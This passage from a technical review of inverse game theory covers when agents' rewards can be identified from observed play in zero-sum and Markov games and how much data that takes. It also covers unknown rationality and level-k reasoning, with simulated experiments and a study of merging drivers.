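These are $m-1$ equations from player 1 and $n-1$ from player 2, or $m+n-2$ in total. Written together as $X\theta=z$, they have exactly one solution if and only if the matrix $X$ has rank $d$, meaning that every change in the weights would change at least one of the predicted log-ratios. A table with a separate weight for each of its $mn$ entries can never meet this condition, because $mn$ is larger than $m+n-2$. The condition is harder to meet in a general-sum game, where each player has its own weights, because, as Bergerault and colleagues note, a player with $n$ actions then supplies only $n-1$ equations.

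A penalty kick illustrates how the condition can fail. The kicker shoots left or right and the goalkeeper dives left or right. Suppose the kicker's payoff is $\theta_1$ if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, plus $\theta_2$ for shooting right, its stronger side, and the goalkeeper's payoff is the negative of this. If the kicker shoots right with probability $p$ and the goalkeeper dives right with probability $q$, the equations at precision 1 are

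$$(1-2q)\,\theta_1+\theta_2=\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad (2p-1)\,\theta_1=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With $\theta_1=2$ and $\theta_2=1$, the kicker shoots right about 62.5% of the time and the goalkeeper dives right about 62.2% of the time. The observer can then solve the second equation for $\theta_1$ and the first for $\theta_2$. But if $\theta_2=0$, both players choose each side half the time, so the second equation becomes $0=0$ and the two equations no longer determine both unknowns. The goalkeeper has no reason to prefer either side, however much a correct guess is worth, so its behaviour contains no information about $\theta_1$.

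When the rank condition holds, the method estimates the choice probabilities from observed frequencies, substitutes them into the equations and solves for the weights by least squares. An exact solution is not generally available because sampling error makes the equations inconsistent. Every action must also occur in the data, since the logarithm of a zero frequency is infinite.

When the rank condition fails, infinitely many weights fit, and the method returns a confidence set:

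$$\hat\Theta=\big\{\theta:\ \lVert\hat X\theta-\hat z\rVert^2\le\kappa,\ \ \lVert\theta\rVert^2\le M\big\}.$$

The hats mark quantities estimated from the data. The threshold $\kappa$ allows for sampling error and shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observations, and $M$ keeps the set bounded. With a suitable $\kappa$, the set contains all the feasible weights with high probability, and its Hausdorff distance from the true feasible set goes to zero. More data removes the sampling error but not the ambiguity, so the set doesn't shrink to a point. A researcher who wants a single answer can take the smallest weights in the set, although this is a choice of convenience, like those in the earlier methods.

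### From one-shot games to Markov games

For Markov games, the method assumes a fixed number of steps and applies the same equations at each step $h$, with action values in place of payoffs. It assumes that the action values are also weighted sums of features, $Q_h(s,a_1,a_2)=\phi(s,a_1,a_2)\cdot\theta_h$. Because the weights are the same in all states, every state contributes another $m+n-2$ equations. Having found $\theta_h$, the method works out the state values, including the entropy terms, and estimates from the data what they will be on average after the next transition. The reward then follows from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of acting now to the value of the next state:

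$$R_h(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_h(s,a_1,a_2)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a_1,a_2\big].$$

According to the paper, the reward at step $h$ is unique exactly when the rank condition holds at that step and all later ones. The choice of features removes the ambiguity about state values that Cao and colleagues found, because the rank condition excludes any combination of features that depends only on the state. Changing the weight of such a combination would shift all the action values in a state equally and leave the log-ratios unchanged.

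The paper's other assumptions make the condition impossible to meet, because they require the transition probabilities to be weighted sums of the same features. Since the probabilities of all the next states add up to one, some weighted sum of the features must equal 1 for every state and joint action. Adding those weights to $\theta_h$ raises every action value by the same amount and changes nobody's behaviour, so the matrix can't have rank $d$. Under these assumptions, the reward can at best be unique up to a constant at each step. The constant doesn't affect predicted behaviour, but the estimated reward need not converge to the true one.

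Cao and colleagues found a different way to determine the state values when a single agent faces a deadline. If the agent's reward is the same at every step and the observer knows how much it values the final state, changes in its policy as the deadline approaches show how much it values future states. The reward is then unique up to a constant, as long as the agent can reach every state in time and its actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. The method for zero-sum games can't use this because it lets the reward differ from step to step. A version for games would also have to account for the opponent, whose policy changes as the deadline approaches, which changes the averages too.

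### Experiments

The tests of the method used simulated players with precision 0.5. In the first one-shot game, one player had four actions and the other had six, which gave eight equations for the weights on the payoff's two features. The experiment was repeated 100 times at each sample size from 1,000 to a million. The errors in the weights and the payoff table fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as expected from sampling error alone.

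In the second game, both players had six actions and the payoff had six features. Ten equations would normally be enough to determine six weights, but the rank condition failed, and the estimated weights did not approach the true ones however much data the method had. The equilibrium calculated from the estimated payoffs did approach the true equilibrium, as it must if the method works, because all the weights in the feasible set imply the same log-ratios and a zero-sum game has only one quantal response equilibrium.

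The Markov game had four states, six steps, five actions per player and two features. The table gives the average errors over 100 repetitions. The policy error is the total variation distance between a player's true choice probabilities and those calculated from the estimated reward, summed over the two players. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions.

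| Sample size | Error in reward | Error in policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times as much data, the policy error fell by a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 expected from sampling error alone. The reward error fell by a factor of only 1.7 and seemed to be levelling off. The researchers take the results as evidence that the method is statistically consistent, but the policy errors support this better than the reward errors. The difference could come from an undetermined constant at each step, or from how the method picks one set of weights from the confidence set. The small policy errors are also a weak test of the reward, because the researchers calculated the policies for the same game that produced the data. In the stag hunt, the table of payoffs that makes Stag dominant would pass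 the same test.

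## How much data it takes to estimate the feasible set

The feasible sets in the last two sections are exact only if the observer knows the agents' policies. In practice, the observer must estimate the policies from a finite record of actions, and in a Markov game it usually has to estimate the transition probabilities too. Barbara and colleagues work out how long the record must be in a simple case. Two players, each with $n$ actions, repeatedly play the same one-shot game. Their action probabilities stay fixed, and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The observer sees only the actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its estimated feasible set must be less than $\varepsilon$ from the true one in Hausdorff distance, meaning that every payoff table in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by less than $\varepsilon$ in every entry.

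### Actions that almost never occur

If both hunters always play Stag, hunter 1's payoffs only have to satisfy $R_1(SS)\ge R_1(HS)$. But if hunter 1 sometimes plays Hare, however rarely, while hunter 2 still always plays Stag, they must satisfy $R_1(SS)=R_1(HS)$.

The two feasible sets are far apart. Payoffs of $R_1(SS)=1$ and $R_1(HS)=-1$ satisfy the inequality, but the nearest payoffs that satisfy the equation are 0 and 0, which changes both entries by 1. The records, however, look almost the same. If $p$ is one in a million, a record of a thousand rounds has a 99.9% chance of containing no Hare. A longer record doesn't solve the problem, because Hare would still probably be absent if $p$ were small enough. Barbara and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1 for every exact equilibrium with a finite amount of data. Metelli and colleagues found a similar problem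 for single agents in 2023.

If Hare appears in the record, hunter 1 must play it with positive probability, so the observer is right to impose the equation. The observer can only go wrong when Hare doesn't appear. It may then miss the equation and keep rewards under which hunter 1 would lose as much as 2 by playing Hare, when it would actually lose nothing.

One remedy is to assume that every action a player uses has a probability of at least $\pi_{\min}$. The chance of missing such an action in $m$ rounds is at most $(1-\pi_{\min})^m$, which falls to $\delta$ when $m=\log(1/\delta)/\log(1/(1-\pi_{\min}))$. For $\pi_{\min}=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 3,000 rounds. Barbara and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, any algorithm needs at least

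$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds in the worst case. The part with $\varepsilon$ is the cost of estimating the probabilities once the observer knows which actions the players use. With five actions each and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it comes to about 800, so most of the data goes into looking for rare actions. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ it comes to 80,000, and rare actions hardly matter. The observer can't check the assumption about $\pi_{\min}$ from the same record, since an even rarer action would probably not appear in it.

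A simple algorithm needs only about this much data. It counts how often each player chose each action and returns all payoff tables for which those frequencies are an equilibrium. For example, in the original stag hunt, hunter 1 is indifferent if hunter 2 plays Stag 25% of the time. If the observer estimates 27% instead, Stag appears to be worth 0.81 to hunter 1 and Hare 0.73. Lowering both of hunter 1's payoffs for Stag by 0.08 restores the tie, so a payoff table close to the true one fits the estimate. In general, if the observer has correctly identified which actions the players use, an adjustment like this changes a player's payoffs by at most four times the summed error in the other player's estimated probabilities. That error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

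### Tolerating small deviations

The other remedy is to require only an $\alpha$-Nash equilibrium, a joint policy whose Nash gap is at most $\alpha$. Let $D=R_1(SS)-R_1(HS)$ be hunter 1's advantage from playing Stag when its partner does. If hunter 1 plays Hare with probability $p$, it would gain $pD$ by always playing Stag and $-(1-p)D$ by always playing Hare. Neither gain may exceed $\alpha$, so

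$$-\frac{\alpha}{1-p}\;\le\;D\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{p}.$$

Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so $D$ can't be larger than 2, and the upper limit matters only when $p$ is above $\alpha/2$. With $\alpha=0.2$, for example, a hunter who never plays Hare has $D$ between −0.2 and 2, and one who plays it 5% of the time has $D$ between −0.21 and 2. The two sets are now almost the same, because playing a bad action this rarely lowers the hunter's expected payoff too little to violate the condition.

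The tolerance also helps when agents make mistakes. In the earlier example where both hunters played Hare by mistake 1% of the time, assuming an exact equilibrium ruled out the true payoffs. Under those payoffs, either hunter would gain only about 0.03 by always playing Stag, so a tolerance of 0.03 is enough to keep the true payoffs in the feasible set.

But a small tolerance makes the set sensitive to the exact probability of a rare action. Take $\alpha=0.1$. If hunter 1 plays Hare 5% of the time, $D$ can be as high as 2, but if it plays Hare 6.5% of the time, the limit is 1.54. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is about 0.23, so an observer who wants an error below 0.1 has to tell the two frequencies apart. With $\alpha=0.01$, it would have to tell 0.5% from 0.65%. The ratio is the same, but Hare now appears only a tenth as often, so this takes about ten times as many rounds.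 Barbara and colleagues show that the worst case requires on the order of

$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,\alpha}$$

rounds. With five actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.01$, this is about 80,000.

The same counting algorithm achieves this rate. An error in the estimated frequencies can shift the payoffs by up to $1/\alpha$ times as much, which would suggest that the data needed grows with $1/\alpha^2$, but one factor of $1/\alpha$ drops out because the errors that matter most come from groups of actions with a combined probability of at most $\alpha/2$. The observed frequency of such a group varies less from sample to sample than that of a common action. The upper bound also has a term of $\sqrt n\log(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon\alpha)$ for actions that the players use but that never appear in the record. This term is no larger than the main one if $\varepsilon$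 is below $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.45 for five actions.

The rates are therefore tight in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors for exact equilibria and for small enough $\varepsilon$ for approximate ones. The lower-bound proofs require $\varepsilon$ below 1/384 for exact equilibria and at most 1/128 for approximate ones, so the figures for $\varepsilon=0.1$ only illustrate the formulas. A particular game may need much less data.

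The same rates hold for zero-sum games, but Barbara and colleagues had to prove this separately. An observer can't estimate the general-sum set and then keep only the zero-sum tables, because this may leave out tables close to true ones or even leave no tables at all. Keeping all nearly zero-sum tables instead could make the set too large.

The tolerance is useful even when the players are at an exact equilibrium. The observer can still estimate the set for some positive $\alpha$. This set always includes the true payoffs, but it also includes payoffs under which the players are making small mistakes. If the players do deviate, the observer has to know by how much, since too small an $\alpha$ can exclude the true payoffs.

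### Markov games with unknown dynamics

Freihaut and Ramponi study Markov games in which the observer also has to learn the transition probabilities. They assume the observer has a generative model, a simulator that samples a next state for any state and joint action the observer chooses. The observer can also see what the agents do in any state. Recordings of normal play would provide much less information, because agents rarely or never take joint actions that are bad for them. The uniform sampling algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state and joint action.

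Here $\varepsilon$ is a Nash gap, not a distance between rewards. For every reward in the true feasible set, the estimated set must contain a reward whose equilibria have a Nash gap of at most $\varepsilon$ under the first reward, and the same must hold with the sets swapped. A reward in the estimated set only has to match some feasible reward, which may be very different from the agents' own, so it may not lead to good behaviour. The Nash gap of over 100 in the earlier example can therefore occur even if the observer knows the feasible set exactly.

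To find out how errors in the dynamics affect the rewards, take a pure equilibrium and a feasible reward with action values $Q_i$ and state values $V_i$. The observer has estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$. It can keep all the values and change only the reward:

$$\hat R_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s').$$

The observed policy is still an equilibrium because no value has changed. The reward has changed by $\gamma\big|\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)(s'\mid s,a)V_i(s')\big|$, apart from some rescaling to keep it within the bounds. Freihaut and Ramponi derive a similar result from the lemma that wrongly fixes the free rewards, but the argument applies to every joint action, so it doesn't need that lemma.

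State values can be as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so errors in the dynamics can grow by that factor when they turn into errors in the reward. The reward errors then add up over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The Nash gap therefore grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the number of samples grows with the fourth power:

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal S|\,\prod_i|\mathcal A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2},$$

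where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $\prod_i|\mathcal A_i|$ the number of joint actions.

With 10 states, two agents with five actions each, rewards of up to 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 810,000 samples for each of 250 combinations of state and joint action, or about 200 million in total. Ten agents have almost 10 million joint actions per state, which raises the total to about 79 trillion samples. These figures omit the proof's constants and logarithms, which would multiply the two-agent figures by several thousand.

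Almost all of these samples are for learning the dynamics. If the observer knows that the equilibrium is pure, it only has to see each agent act once in each state, which takes 20 observations with two agents. An observer who already knows the dynamics, for example from the rules of a board game, would need only these 20. But assuming a pure equilibrium rules out the rare actions that caused problems in one-shot games. If an agent plays another action once in a thousand times, 20 observations will almost certainly miss it. The observer may then infer that this action would lose the agent a lot of reward when it would lose none.

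Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge that the bound grows exponentially with the number of agents, and point out that learning a Nash equilibrium also takes exponentially many samples in the worst case. Part of the growth comes from measuring errors by the Nash gap. If the observer only wanted a small Hausdorff distance between the sets of rewards, it could ignore joint actions in which two or more agents depart from a pure equilibrium, because the Nash condition doesn't constrain the rewards for those actions. With ten agents and five actions each, it would then need to consider only 41 joint actions per state instead of almost 10 million. The ignored joint actions matter for the Nash gap because an estimated reward can have additional equilibria in which the agents play them.

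### Estimating noisy policies

If the agents play a quantal response equilibrium, the observer also has to estimate their choice probabilities. For two agents, Freihaut and Ramponi bound the error in agent 1's reward by

$$\frac{2}{\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,\hat\pi_2(a_2\mid s)}\Big[\tfrac{1}{\eta_1}\big|\log\pi_1(a_1\mid s)-\log\hat\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\big|+\gamma\max_b\Big|\sum_{s'}(P-\hat P)(s'\mid s,a_1,b)V_1(s')\Big|+R_{\max}\sum_b\big|\pi_2(b\mid s)-\hat\pi_2(b\mid s)\big|\Big].$$

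The term with logarithms accounts for errors in agent 1's own policy. At precision 1, estimating a probability of 50% as 49% adds only 0.02, but estimating 2% as 1% adds 0.69. The term with $P-\hat P$ accounts for errors in the dynamics, as before.

The last term covers how errors in agent 2's policy change the weights in agent 1's average reward. The formula leaves out how these errors also change the transitions in agent 1's induced decision problem. Including this effect replaces $R_{\max}$ with about $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The final sample bound doesn't change, because its proof already multiplies all the terms by this larger factor.

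That bound equals the bound for pure equilibria divided by $\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which either agent plays any action in any state. The power is four because the fraction in front of the brackets can be about $1/\Delta_{\min}^2$, and the number of samples needed grows as the inverse square of the allowed error. With five actions, $\Delta_{\min}$ is at most 0.2, so the earlier 200 million samples would become at least about 130 billion. If the rarest action has a probability of 0.01, they would become about 20 quadrillion.

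The theorem covers only two agents. With ten agents, the same construction would divide by the probability of the other nine agents' joint action, which could be as low as $\Delta_{\min}^9$. Changing only the number of joint actions in the formula, from 25 to $5^{10}$, would therefore understate the bound.

A small regularisation weight means high precision, which makes $\Delta_{\min}$ small, whereas Freihaut and Ramponi suggest that it can be large in this case. In the stag hunt, raising both hunters' precision from 0.5 to 1 makes Hare rarer and increases $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$ from about 160 to 77,000. Very low precision amplifies errors in the log-probabilities, because the error formula multiplies them by $1/\eta_1$. The stated rate doesn't include precision.

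The fourth power probably exaggerates the difficulty. It arises because the proof adjusts agent 1's reward against just one of agent 2's actions, which may be rare. The observer could instead add the same correction to agent 1's rewards against all of agent 2's actions. The average then changes by exactly that correction, so there is no need to divide by a probability. The errors in the log-probabilities still grow as actions become rarer, but with the paper's own bound on them, the factor would be $1/\Delta_{\min}^2$ instead of $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$. (The limits on the size of rewards would need separate treatment.)

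The proof has other weaknesses. One lemma bounds $1/(\pi_2\hat\pi_2)$ by a quantity that goes to zero as the data grow, although the fraction is always at least 1. The factor $\gamma^2$ implies that a one-shot game with $\gamma=0$ needs no samples, but the observer would still have to estimate the policies.

Another gap, which also affects the bound for pure equilibria, is that the proofs treat the value function as fixed in advance, although it depends on an equilibrium calculated from the estimated dynamics. A simple way to cover every possible value function is to estimate each distribution over next states accurately as a whole, which multiplies the number of samples by about the number of states. The same factor separates the paper's two rates for estimating the transitions in an induced decision problem, which is proportional to $|\mathcal S|$ in the main text but has $|\mathcal S|^2$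 in the appendix theorem.

Unlike the rates for one-shot games, the bounds for Markov games are only upper bounds, so they don't show that an observer needs hundreds of millions of samples in a game with ten states. Freihaut and Ramponi also leave open how much an observer could learn from a fixed recording, without a generative model. They expect learning rewards this way to be hard, because even when the rewards are known, learning from recorded play requires the data to cover more of the possible behaviour in a game than with a single agent.

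## Inferring rewards when the agents' rationality is unknown

The calculations with quantal response equilibrium treated the agents' precision as known, but an observer of people or animals usually doesn't know it. Suppose an agent picks the better of two actions 88% of the time. A reward gap of 1 at precision 2 would produce this frequency, and so would a gap of 4 at precision 0.5, because the logit formula depends only on the product of the two. The observer therefore can't tell from this frequency alone whether the agent cares little about the outcome but chooses carefully, or cares a lot but chooses carelessly.

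Markov games have the same ambiguity. Multiplying all rewards by 4 and dividing all precisions by 4 also multiplies every state value by 4, including the bonuses for randomising, so the policies stay the same. A longer record of the same behaviour doesn't resolve the ambiguity. This is harmless if the observer only wants to predict what the same agents will do elsewhere, since both sets of rewards and precisions predict the same choices. It matters when the observer compares the rewards with something outside the model, for example to find out how large a toll would make a driver change route.

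### A normalisation in place of a known precision

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* extends the method for zero-sum games in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* to players with an unknown precision $\eta$, which both must share. The payoff is again a weighted sum of $d$ known features with weights $\theta$. If $y$ lists the log-ratios of the players' choice probabilities, the earlier equations become

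$$\eta\,X\theta=y .$$

This system is bilinear: it is linear in the weights for a given precision and in the precision for given weights, but the two unknowns multiply each other. The observer can still find their product $\beta=\eta\theta$ by least squares, as before. To separate them, the method assumes that the list of weights has a known length $C$ (the square root of the sum of squares), which gives

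$$\hat\eta=\frac{\lVert\hat\beta\rVert}{C},\qquad \hat\theta=\frac{\hat\beta}{\hat\eta}.$$

In the earlier penalty kick example, the weights were 2 for a wrong dive by the goalkeeper and 1 for shooting to the kicker's stronger side, and the precision was 1. From the players' frequencies, the observer can infer the product of the precision and each weight, which gives 2 and 1. If it assumes that the weight vector has length 1, it gets weights of 0.89 and 0.45 and a precision of 2.24. The behaviour determines only the ratio of the weights, so their size depends entirely on the assumed length.

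The paper proves that the weights and the precision are then unique if and only if $X$ has rank $d$ and the players don't choose all actions equally often. The second condition is redundant, because if $X$ has rank $d$ and the weights aren't all zero, $X\theta$ can't be zero, so the choices can't be uniform at any positive precision. If the rank condition fails, many products $\beta$ fit, and the normalisation gives only a lower bound on the precision, which is the length of the shortest $\beta$ that fits divided by $C$.

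In simulated games with ten actions per player and five features, the errors in both the weights and the precision fell roughly with the square root of the sample size, as the theory predicts. The researchers also compared the blind method with the earlier one, which needs a value for the precision. The true precision was 0.5, the true weights had length 1, and each method received 10,000 observations:

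| Method | Precision used | Error in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Estimated | 0.124 |
| Known precision | 0.5 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Known precision | 1 | 0.503 |
| Known precision | 0.25 | 1.045 |

The large errors in the last two rows are almost entirely errors of scale. Doubling the assumed precision halves the weights, which alone produces an error of 0.5, and halving the precision doubles the weights, which produces an error of 1. The researchers take the table as evidence that the blind method nearly matches an oracle even without prior knowledge of the precision. But they gave the blind method the correct length of the weights instead, which is just as informative about scale and probably explains why the method did slightly better than the oracle.

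In another test, they gave the blind method a length between a tenth of the true one and ten times the true one. The relative weights stayed accurate throughout, while the estimated precision was wrong by the corresponding factor. Both results were inevitable because the least-squares step doesn't use the length. The length also depends on the units of the features. If a driver's reward includes distance, switching from kilometres to metres divides that weight by 1,000, so an observer who assumes length 1 in both cases will get different precisions for the same driver.

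For Markov games, the method fixes the length of the vector of weights that determine the action values, rather than the rewards. Knowing this length in advance is a less natural assumption, because action values also depend on the dynamics, the discount factor and, through the bonuses for randomising, the precision. The theory requires known dynamics and regular visits to every state. But in a simulated game with eight states, estimating the dynamics from the same record made almost no difference to the error in the rewards.

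If the agents have different precisions, treating them as equal can distort more than the scale of the inferred rewards. In the earlier stag hunt, where the hunters' precisions were 0.5 and 1, an observer who knew both could infer that switching from Stag to Hare changes a hunter's payoff by −3 if the partner plays Stag and by 1 if the partner plays Hare. An observer who wrongly gave both hunters precision 1 would infer changes of about −0.5 and −8 from the same frequencies. This observer would wrongly conclude that a hunter whose partner plays Hare does better by staying with Stag.

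### Depth of reasoning

Agents can also fall short of perfect rationality by not thinking far enough ahead about each other. Quantal response equilibrium allows for mistakes but still requires every agent to predict the others correctly. Level-k reasoning drops this requirement. A level-0 agent follows some simple rule $\pi_i^{(0)}$ that the observer specifies. A level-1 agent assumes that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 agent assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. In the quantal version, agents above level 0 also choose noisily. A level-$k$ agent's policy $\pi_i^{(k)}$ follows the logit formula, with these action values:

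$$\bar Q_i^{(k)}(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}^{(k-1)}(a_{-i}\mid s)\Big[R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{b}\bar Q_i^{(k)}(s',b)\Big].$$

(The maximum means that the agent expects to choose perfectly from the next step on, although it will make mistakes then too.)

In an equilibrium, the agents' policies depend on each other, so they all have to be found at once. Level-k policies depend only on the level below. Once the level-0 policies are fixed, each level-1 policy is the solution to an ordinary single-agent problem, and the level-1 policies then define the problems for level 2. With two agents and two levels, there are four such problems. The process always ends, and it gives one policy per level for each agent. For example, the stag hunt at precision 4 has three quantal response equilibria, but a level-1 hunter, who expects a partner to choose at random, plays Stag 98% of the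 time, and a level-2 hunter almost always plays it.

The model still makes the strong assumption that a level-2 agent knows its partner's reward, which the agent needs to predict what a level-1 partner will do. A level-2 agent's behaviour therefore contains information about both agents' rewards, so the observer has to infer them together. Models of agents who are unsure of each other's goals relax the assumption that partners' rewards are known.

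### Learning rewards and levels together

*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) and *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021), both from Berkeley, introduced this kind of inference for Markov games. In both, the observer sees trajectories but not the agents' levels, and assumes that each agent keeps the same level throughout a trajectory.

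Let $w$ stand for the unknown reward weights of all the agents. The observer starts by considering every level equally likely. After each action, it updates the probability $b_{i,t}(k)$ that agent $i$ is at level $k$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{i,t}(k)=\frac{b_{i,t-1}(k)\,\pi_i^{(k)}(a_{i,t}\mid s_t;w)}{\sum_{k'}b_{i,t-1}(k')\,\pi_i^{(k')}(a_{i,t}\mid s_t;w)} .$$

For example, suppose a level-1 driver would accelerate with probability 0.6 in some situation and a level-2 driver with probability 0.2. If the two levels are equally likely at first, seeing the driver accelerate once raises the probability of level 1 to 75%, and seeing it again in the same situation raises it to 90%. These probabilities change whenever the current guess about the rewards changes.

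The earlier paper chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_t\sum_i\log\sum_k b_{i,t-1}(k)\,\pi_i^{(k)}(a_{i,t}\mid s_t;w).$$

The authors call this an approximation, but by the chain rule of probability it is exactly the log-likelihood of the trajectory when the levels are unknown and constant. The later paper uses the final level probabilities to average the log-likelihoods of the separate levels:

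$$\sum_i\sum_k b_{i,T}(k)\sum_t\log\pi_i^{(k)}(a_{i,t}\mid s_t;w).$$

This is larger than the exact log-likelihood unless the observer has learned nothing about the levels. With $L$ possible levels, the difference can reach $\log L$ for each agent in each trajectory. The later objective therefore favours rewards that make the levels look certain, but the effect is small if the trajectories are long.

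Both methods climb the gradient of their objective. The main ingredient is

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_i^{(k)}(a_i\mid s)}{\partial w}=\eta_i\Big[\frac{\partial\bar Q_i^{(k)}(s,a_i)}{\partial w}-\sum_b\pi_i^{(k)}(b\mid s)\frac{\partial\bar Q_i^{(k)}(s,b)}{\partial w}\Big],$$

which shifts the weights so that the observed action gains value relative to the alternatives. The derivative of an action value depends on how the weights change the reward, the value of the next state and the policies one level down. The computation therefore starts at level 0 and works upwards, like the computation of the policies themselves. Because a maximum isn't always differentiable, the methods replace it with $\big(\sum_b \bar Q_i(s,b)^\kappa\big)^{1/\kappa}$, which approaches the maximum as $\kappa$ grows, provided that the values are positive. The search may stop at a local optimum. Neither method estimates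 the precision, so the scale of the rewards still rests on the value that the researchers supply.

### Agents who misjudge risks

The 2020 paper combines levels with cumulative prospect theory, a description of how people evaluate gambles. People in this model give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. For gains, a probability $p$ of the best outcome counts as

$$\frac{p^{c}}{\big(p^{c}+(1-p)^{c}\big)^{1/c}} .$$

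The simulations used $c=0.5$, so the agents treat a 10% chance as 20% and a 90% chance as 59%. They also value a total reward of $x$ at only $x^{0.7}$. Prospect theory's best-known idea, that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, doesn't apply here because the convergence proofs require all rewards to be at least 1.

In the simulated game, two agents must leave a room through different doors without hitting obstacles or each other. A level-0 agent is a follower who adapts to the other's next move. A level-1 agent expects the other to be a follower and make way, so it behaves aggressively. A level-2 agent expects that aggression and holds back. When neither agent distorted probabilities, two level-1 agents failed most often, and a level-1 agent paired with a level-2 agent did best. Distorting probabilities helped pairs of level-1 agents, who became less confident that the other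 would make way, but it made the other pairs fail more often.

The observer then received 100 pairs of trajectories from agents with mixed levels and had to infer 25 location rewards per agent, the parameter $c$ and the levels. It identified the two agents' levels correctly in 86% and 92% of trajectories, where guessing between two levels would give 50%. The inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.865 and 0.893. A single-agent method that ignored both levels and risk, and treated the other agent's path as known in advance, achieved correlations of 0.615 and 0.462.

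The researchers generated these trajectories with the same model they used for inference, so the comparison shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the levels and how much from the risk parameter, because the baseline lacked both. A correlation also doesn't measure errors in the scale of the rewards.

### Merging drivers

The 2021 paper applies the method, without the risk part, to real drivers. The researchers took 45 forced merges from a public dataset of recorded traffic, using 30 to learn the rewards and 15 to test them. In each merge, one driver has to move into a lane that another already occupies. Each driver's reward is a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety. A level-0 driver maximises immediate reward as if the other car were a stationary object.

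There were two baselines. One assumes that every driver reasons exactly one step deep. The other assigns the roles of leader and follower in advance and lets each driver respond to the other's recorded path as if it were already known. The researchers generated new trajectories from the inferred rewards and compared them with the test data:

| Method | Average distance from real trajectories | Correct decisions to yield or not |
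|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone one step deep | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

In one test merge, both drivers accelerated, then the merging driver slowed slightly and sped up again when the other braked. The method with inferred reasoning levels reproduced this behavior. With one step of reasoning, both simulated drivers waited for each other until the end of the lane forced a decision.

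A test set of 15 merges is small, and the 20-point lead over the next best method amounts to three merges. The test also measures only prediction, because the drivers' true rewards are unknown. The inferred rewards depended heavily on how the drivers were assumed to reason. With inferred levels of reasoning, the merging driver balanced safety, progress and comfort, while the driver already in the lane cared mostly about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues find this plausible because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. But when both drivers were assumed to use one-step reasoning, the same 30 merges implied that both cared mainly about safety and comfort. Under the leader-follower assumption, the driver in the lane appeared to care mostly about safety or mostly about progress, depending on where the search started.

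Later work has used the same recursion mainly for prediction. *Social Motion Prediction with Cognitive Hierarchies* (2023), for example, trains a separate neural network for each level to forecast how people move in a group. Other papers have examined whether levels can be inferred from behaviour at all.

### Several explanations for one choice

The stag hunt shows how levels and rewards can stand in for each other. Suppose an observer sees a hunter play Stag 73% of the time and knows that its precision is 1, that Hare-Hare pays 1 and that mismatches pay nothing. The payoffs are the same for both hunters, and only the one for Stag-Stag is unknown. The observer's answer depends on what it believes about the hunter:

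| Assumption about the hunter | Inferred payoff for Stag-Stag |
|---|---|
| Level 1, expecting a partner who always plays Stag | 1.00 |
| Level 1, expecting a partner who chooses at random | 3.00 |
| Level 2, starting from the same random level 0 | 2.13 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 1.74 |

All four fit the record perfectly. The first two differ only in the level-0 policy, which nobody observes and the level-k model doesn't determine. The two Berkeley papers use different level-0 policies. A driver has reason to push in if they expect the other driver to be a follower, and to wait if they expect the other driver to carry on regardless. The same cautious merge could therefore count as level 2 under one assumption and level 1 under the other.

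Even when the observer knows the payoffs, levels can be impossible to tell apart. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that an observer can infer a level only if each level leads to a different action. In their example negotiation, two players each claim some of the items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If there are ten identical items and a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player should claim the other four, and a level-2 player should claim six, just as level 0 does. In a stag hunt without noise, the best response to Hare is Hare, so if level 0 plays Hare, every higher level does too.

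Zhang and Sarkar designed a game that avoids this. Five players in a ring each ask for between 1 and 20 points and earn bonuses for being exactly 3 below one neighbour or exactly 7 above the other. Starting from 20, the successive best responses are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so the first ten levels all choose different numbers. This works because the experimenter sets the bonuses. If the bonuses are unknown, the observer doesn't know which number belongs to which level.

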